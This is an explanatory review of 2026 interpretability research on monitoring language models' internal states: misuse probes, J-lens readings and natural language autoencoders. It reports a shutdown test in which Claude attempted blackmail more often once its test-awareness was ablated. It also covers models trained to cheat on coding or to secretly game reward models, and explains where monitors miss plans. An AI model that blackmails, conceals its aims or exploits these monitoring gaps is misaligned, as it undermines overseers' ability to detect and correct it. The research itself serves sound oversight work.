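Companies already monitor models' internal states for misuse, for which they do have labelled examples. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read one fixed layer in the middle of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of the work went into combining signals from different token positions, because a few harmful lines can be easy to miss in a long prompt.

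Suppose a prompt has 10,000 tokens, of which 20 consecutive ones score 5 for harm and the rest score −1. The average is −0.99, so a probe that averages over the prompt would pass it. One of Kramár and colleagues' designs instead takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest:

score = max over t of (Σ α_j v_j / Σ α_j), with j running from t − 9 to t

Here v_j is the evidence of harm at token j, and α_j is a weight that the probe computes from the vector at that token. In the example, this score is 5 however long the prompt is.

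Probes need little extra computation because they reuse vectors the model has already computed. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model check each prompt. When they used a probe but sent the 8% of prompts it was least certain about to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error rate was lower than with either method alone, though the error bars are wide. Google used these findings when it deployed probes in Gemini.

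Anthropic avoids choosing a layer by using many of them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built linear probes to catch attempts to extract information about weapons. A probe can join the vectors from several layers into one long vector at each token:

ψ(t) = [h(ℓ₁, t); h(ℓ₂, t); …]

The probe for Claude Sonnet 4 uses all the layers, with weights learned in training. A probe screens every exchange, and a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier, examines only the suspicious ones. The system uses less than a fortieth of the compute needed to run a language-model classifier on every exchange, and it flags 0.05% of real traffic.

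Neither company needed to know the depth precisely. But Anthropic's solution doesn't carry over to unspoken plans, because training can set the weights for all the layers only if it has labelled examples.

### Finding a place to read without labels

In November 2026, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, proposed a way to choose layers and token positions without labels. The researcher lists words connected with the subject of interest, such as direction of movement. J-lens loudness is the logarithm of the total probability that the J-lens gives to these words at layer ℓ and position i:

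loudness(ℓ, i) = log Σ lens(h(ℓ, i))_v, summed over all words v in the list

If the lens gives "left" a probability of 0.20, "up" 0.10, "horizontal" 0.05 and the other listed words zero, the loudness is log 0.35, or about −1.05. Values closer to zero are louder. The loudest layer has the highest average loudness over positions and texts, and the loudest positions are those with the highest values at that layer.

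They tested the method on the maze task from Arghal and colleagues, using GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They cut a model's reasoning off at a token and made it answer immediately, to find out which move it would choose at that point. Probes then predicted this answer from the vector at that token. The table gives balanced accuracy at the loudest positions in GPT-OSS-20B, where guessing scores 0.25.

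| Layer (depth) | How one would choose it | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (50%) | Middle of the model | 0.798 | 0.846 |
| 15 (63%) | Highest loudness | 0.800 | 0.857 |
| 17 (71%) | Best in a full layer sweep | 0.818 | 0.873 |

Accuracy hardly changed between layers 11 and 20, so almost any choice in that range would have worked. Dimofte and colleagues conclude that picking the loudest layer is not clearly better than picking a middle one here. In the Qwen model, the loudest layer, 27 of 40, was also the best for both probes. But the team had fitted the lens at only nine layers, and a linear probe did equally well at layer 19, near the middle.

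Choosing positions helped much more than choosing the layer. At every layer of GPT-OSS-20B, probes were 0.12 to 0.16 more accurate at the 20 loudest positions in each piece of reasoning than at 20 random ones. In the Qwen model, the gain was up to 0.25. Moving from the loudest layer to the best one gained less than 0.02. Loudness for words about the maze's layout did not predict how well probes could read the direction, so loud positions were not just informative in general.

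Some loud positions are places where the model writes "left" or "up". Accuracy still rose with loudness after the researchers removed these words and the two tokens on either side. But many of the loudest remaining tokens belong to coordinates such as "(1,7) -> (2,7)", which also spell out a move, so the result is only weak evidence about plans that do not appear in the text.

Loudness also shows where a model is processing direction, but not which direction. When Dimofte and colleagues predicted the move from the lens's highest-ranked of the four direction words, balanced accuracy at layer 15 was 0.266, barely above guessing. A probe did far better at the same positions, but it needed labels for training.

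The researcher also has to write the word list, which had 446 tokens for GPT-OSS-20B. The exact list matters little, since removing a random fifth of it never changed which layer had the strongest signal. But the researcher has to know what the plan is about, because a list of direction words won't help find a plan to deceive the user.

### Words that surface in audits

An auditor who doesn't know the subject can read the J-lens's top words directly. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies the lens to a safety test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" as it read the emails about the affair, and "survival" and "threat" as it read about the shutdown. The lens also showed "fake"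 and "fictional" early in the prompt, which suggests that the model recognised the situation as artificial.

To test whether this recognition affected the model's behaviour, Anthropic's researchers removed the J-lens directions for "fake", "fictional", "simulation" and similar words throughout the workspace band. The share of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. In most responses the model still refused, on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

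Nanda finds this less convincing than the readings themselves. Removing these directions also makes the model less likely to write words such as "fake", and a model that has written that it is being tested may behave differently afterwards. Blackmail could therefore have increased because the model stopped writing down its suspicion, whether or not it still silently recognised the test.

The same paper scores test recognition by taking the average log-probability that the lens gives to "fictional" and "simulation", subtracting the average for 100 unrelated words, and averaging the result over the workspace band. This is close to loudness with a two-word list and a baseline. When the researchers rewrote test prompts to look more like real use, the score fell on all 11 sets of tests they tried, and the fall was statistically significant on eight. But the score doesn't reliably detect tests,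 since only 10 of 16 evaluations scored higher on average than ordinary conversations with Claude.

Researchers deliberately trained two models to misbehave, so it is known what a monitor should find in them. One learned to cheat on programming tasks, first through training on documents that described ways of cheating and then through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Anthropic's researchers gave it 40 ordinary coding requests and made each reply begin with "I". At that word, the J-lens showed terms such as "secretly", "trick" and "fraud", but it showed almost none in a comparison model.

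Many of these words were already present after the model was trained on the documents, before reinforcement learning rewarded any cheating, so they may reflect the documents' content rather than an intention to cheat. However, reinforcement learning did strengthen the signal.

The other model had learned to aim for high scores from the reward models used in training. It treated these reward models as having fixed biases, such as favoring chocolate in recipes, and it concealed its aim from users. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words at the start of its replies, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a comparison model, and the logit lens did not show them in the trained model either.

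Nanda was impressed by this result but doubts how well it applies to ordinary models, because such training may keep a narrow subject constantly active. The researchers also knew the aim when they chose which words to count. Someone who didn't know it would have had to notice "reward" and "bias" among words such as "chat", "bot" and "prompt".

### Descriptions instead of word lists

Natural language autoencoders produce sentences instead of single words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model. The first receives a vector h from one layer and writes a short description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the vector as ĥ. Training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, which the researchers measure as

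explained variance = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average vector. As with R², a perfect score is 1. The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions need no labels, but the researchers have to choose a layer before training. For three Claude models, they chose a layer two-thirds of the way through. An open version for Qwen2.5-7B, released as *nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av*, uses layer 20 of 28 (71% depth) and has an explained variance of 0.75.

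In one audit, auditors who made this usual choice would have missed the main finding. The audited model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that secretly tried to please reward models. An autoencoder at two-thirds depth often mentioned individual biases that the model exploited, but not reward models. An autoencoder just before the midpoint mentioned reward models, and sometimes named the invented Oxford study from which the model had learned about their biases. Apparently, both layers held information about what the model was doing, and the earlier one also held information about why.

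Fraser-Taliente and colleagues knew to try the earlier layer because a previous study had found a feature for reward-model bias there. An auditor of a new model would not have that clue, but could use the J-lens, which takes little enough compute to apply at every layer of the workspace band. Autoencoders are harder to use this way because each layer needs its own.

Reading at the wrong depth might also explain why an edit failed to change a rhyme in Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of the model's state at a line break, turned the edited text back into a vector, and replaced the model's own vector with it. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, whose autoencoder read the layer where earlier work had located the plan. But the two models may also plan differently.

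### Checking whether a description is true

The two copies could develop a private code, so a good reconstruction doesn't prove that a description means what it appears to mean. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Explained variance fell only slightly, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text.

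They also tested whether editing a description would change behaviour as expected. They told Opus 4.6 in a system prompt that even numbers earned a reward, then asked it in a user message for a random odd number. The model usually gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers took descriptions of the model's state at one token of the system prompt and changed "reward" to "penalty". They then steered the model at that token, using the difference between the vectors reconstructed from the original and edited descriptions. The model gave odd numbers more often than when it was steered with a random vector. The edit didn't mention odd numbers or any particular answer, so it probably changed how the model represented the reward. This is better causal evidence about an unspoken goal than a description alone, though the model's behaviour on this prompt was sensitive to small details.

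The researchers can't observe whether the model recognises a test, so they varied conditions that should make recognition more or less likely. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if the description of any one token referred to a test. More realistic prompts tended to lower the share of aware responses. Steering the model towards the idea of being tested raised that share, and steering it away lowered it.

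Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions showed signs that the model suspected a test in 16% of tests for destructive actions during coding, though the model never stated a suspicion in those tests. The descriptions showed such signs on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. In real conversations, the rate was below 1%. These rates don't measure how strongly the model believed it was being tested, and they would change if the researchers sampled more tokens.

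The choice of tokens caused an obvious error on the blackmail test, where the autoencoder detected awareness less often than the model stated it. A sample of fifty tokens can easily miss a short remark in a response several thousand tokens long. Even for tokens next to such remarks, the autoencoder's descriptions often did not mention a test.

The J-lens score for test recognition agrees partly with the autoencoder. The autoencoder flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions from audits of Opus 4.6, and the J-lens score separated those 198 from a sample of 594 unflagged positions with an AUROC of 0.853. Because flagged positions are so rare, a threshold that caught half of them would also pick out about 65 unflagged positions for each one it caught, assuming both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread. Some of the unflagged positions could be cases that the autoencoder missed.

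### What the extra information is worth to an auditor

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent investigate why the Haiku 3.5 model behaved oddly. The agent could talk to the model but not see its training data. According to Anthropic, it found the hidden motive in only 12–15% of attempts with an autoencoder, and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. The autoencoder read the layer just before the midpoint, so these figures depend on a good choice of depth.

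In another comparison, an agent checked 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 had been representing in six transcripts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that J-lens readings from a single layer, at 71% depth, worked about as well as an autoencoder on four of the transcripts. On a transcript about exploiting a reward, the J-lens agent scored 4.5 out of 10 and the autoencoder agent scored 10.0. The comparison favours autoencoders, because the researchers took the correct answers from the autoencoder paper. It also leaves out the J-lens's main practical advantage, which is that an agent can use it to read many layers with little extra work.

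An autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for each vector it reads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Training also takes a lot of compute. The reinforcement learning stage for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. Knowing where to look is therefore more useful with autoencoders than with tools that need less compute. An auditor with some suspicion to base the word list on could use J-lens loudness to pick tokens for an autoencoder to describe. Neither paper tries this combination.

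### What these readings can miss

In one audit, the J-lens showed "prompt", "injection" and "fake" while Claude Opus 4.5 was reading fabricated search results, which the model then ignored in its answer. The lens shows only single tokens, so "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears as separate words. Nanda would not have thought of prompt injection as an explanation from the transcript alone, and considers the case good evidence that the lens can suggest hypotheses.

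Auditors can also form the wrong hypothesis from a list of words. In another audit, Opus 4.6 received a wrong result from a software tool and reported the correct value without mentioning the discrepancy. The word "hiding" had appeared in the J-lens before the tool returned anything, so it can't have referred to concealing the error. It probably reflected the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. An auditor who saw only that word might have inferred a plan to deceive.

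Autoencoders make the relation between ideas explicit, but they also produce made-up details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the autoencoders' claims about a text's general theme were more often correct than claims about names or quotations, and that claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable. They could check these claims against the text, but claims about a model's plans are harder to check and may be less accurate.

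Independent evidence sometimes shows whether an autoencoder's description is correct. An early version of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English messages in Russian or another language. Autoencoder descriptions indicated that the model had taken the user for a native speaker of that language, often before any plausible clue had appeared. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

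Behaviour that needs no verbalizable plan is a more serious problem for monitoring. Sonnet 4.5 can write fluent Spanish without using the word "Spanish" in its J-space, and a harmful habit that training has reinforced often enough might likewise bypass the workspace. For this reason, Anthropic's researchers don't claim that monitoring the J-space would be sufficient. Choosing a better layer within the workspace band would not solve this problem, because the relevant words might not appear at any layer.

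Nanda considers the J-lens useful for generating hypotheses but less useful for confirming them, and wants more data on false positives. A commenter on his review supplied a little by testing a published lens for Qwen2.5-7B on a model that silently followed hints. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this on held-out examples, compared with 0.690 for a classifier that only counted words in the transcript. The difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance as the criterion for success. Removing the written reasoning lowered the lens's score to 0.620, but removing random passages of the same length lowered it about as much, to 0.59. The test therefore leaves open whether the lens detected anything that a reader of the transcript could not have found.
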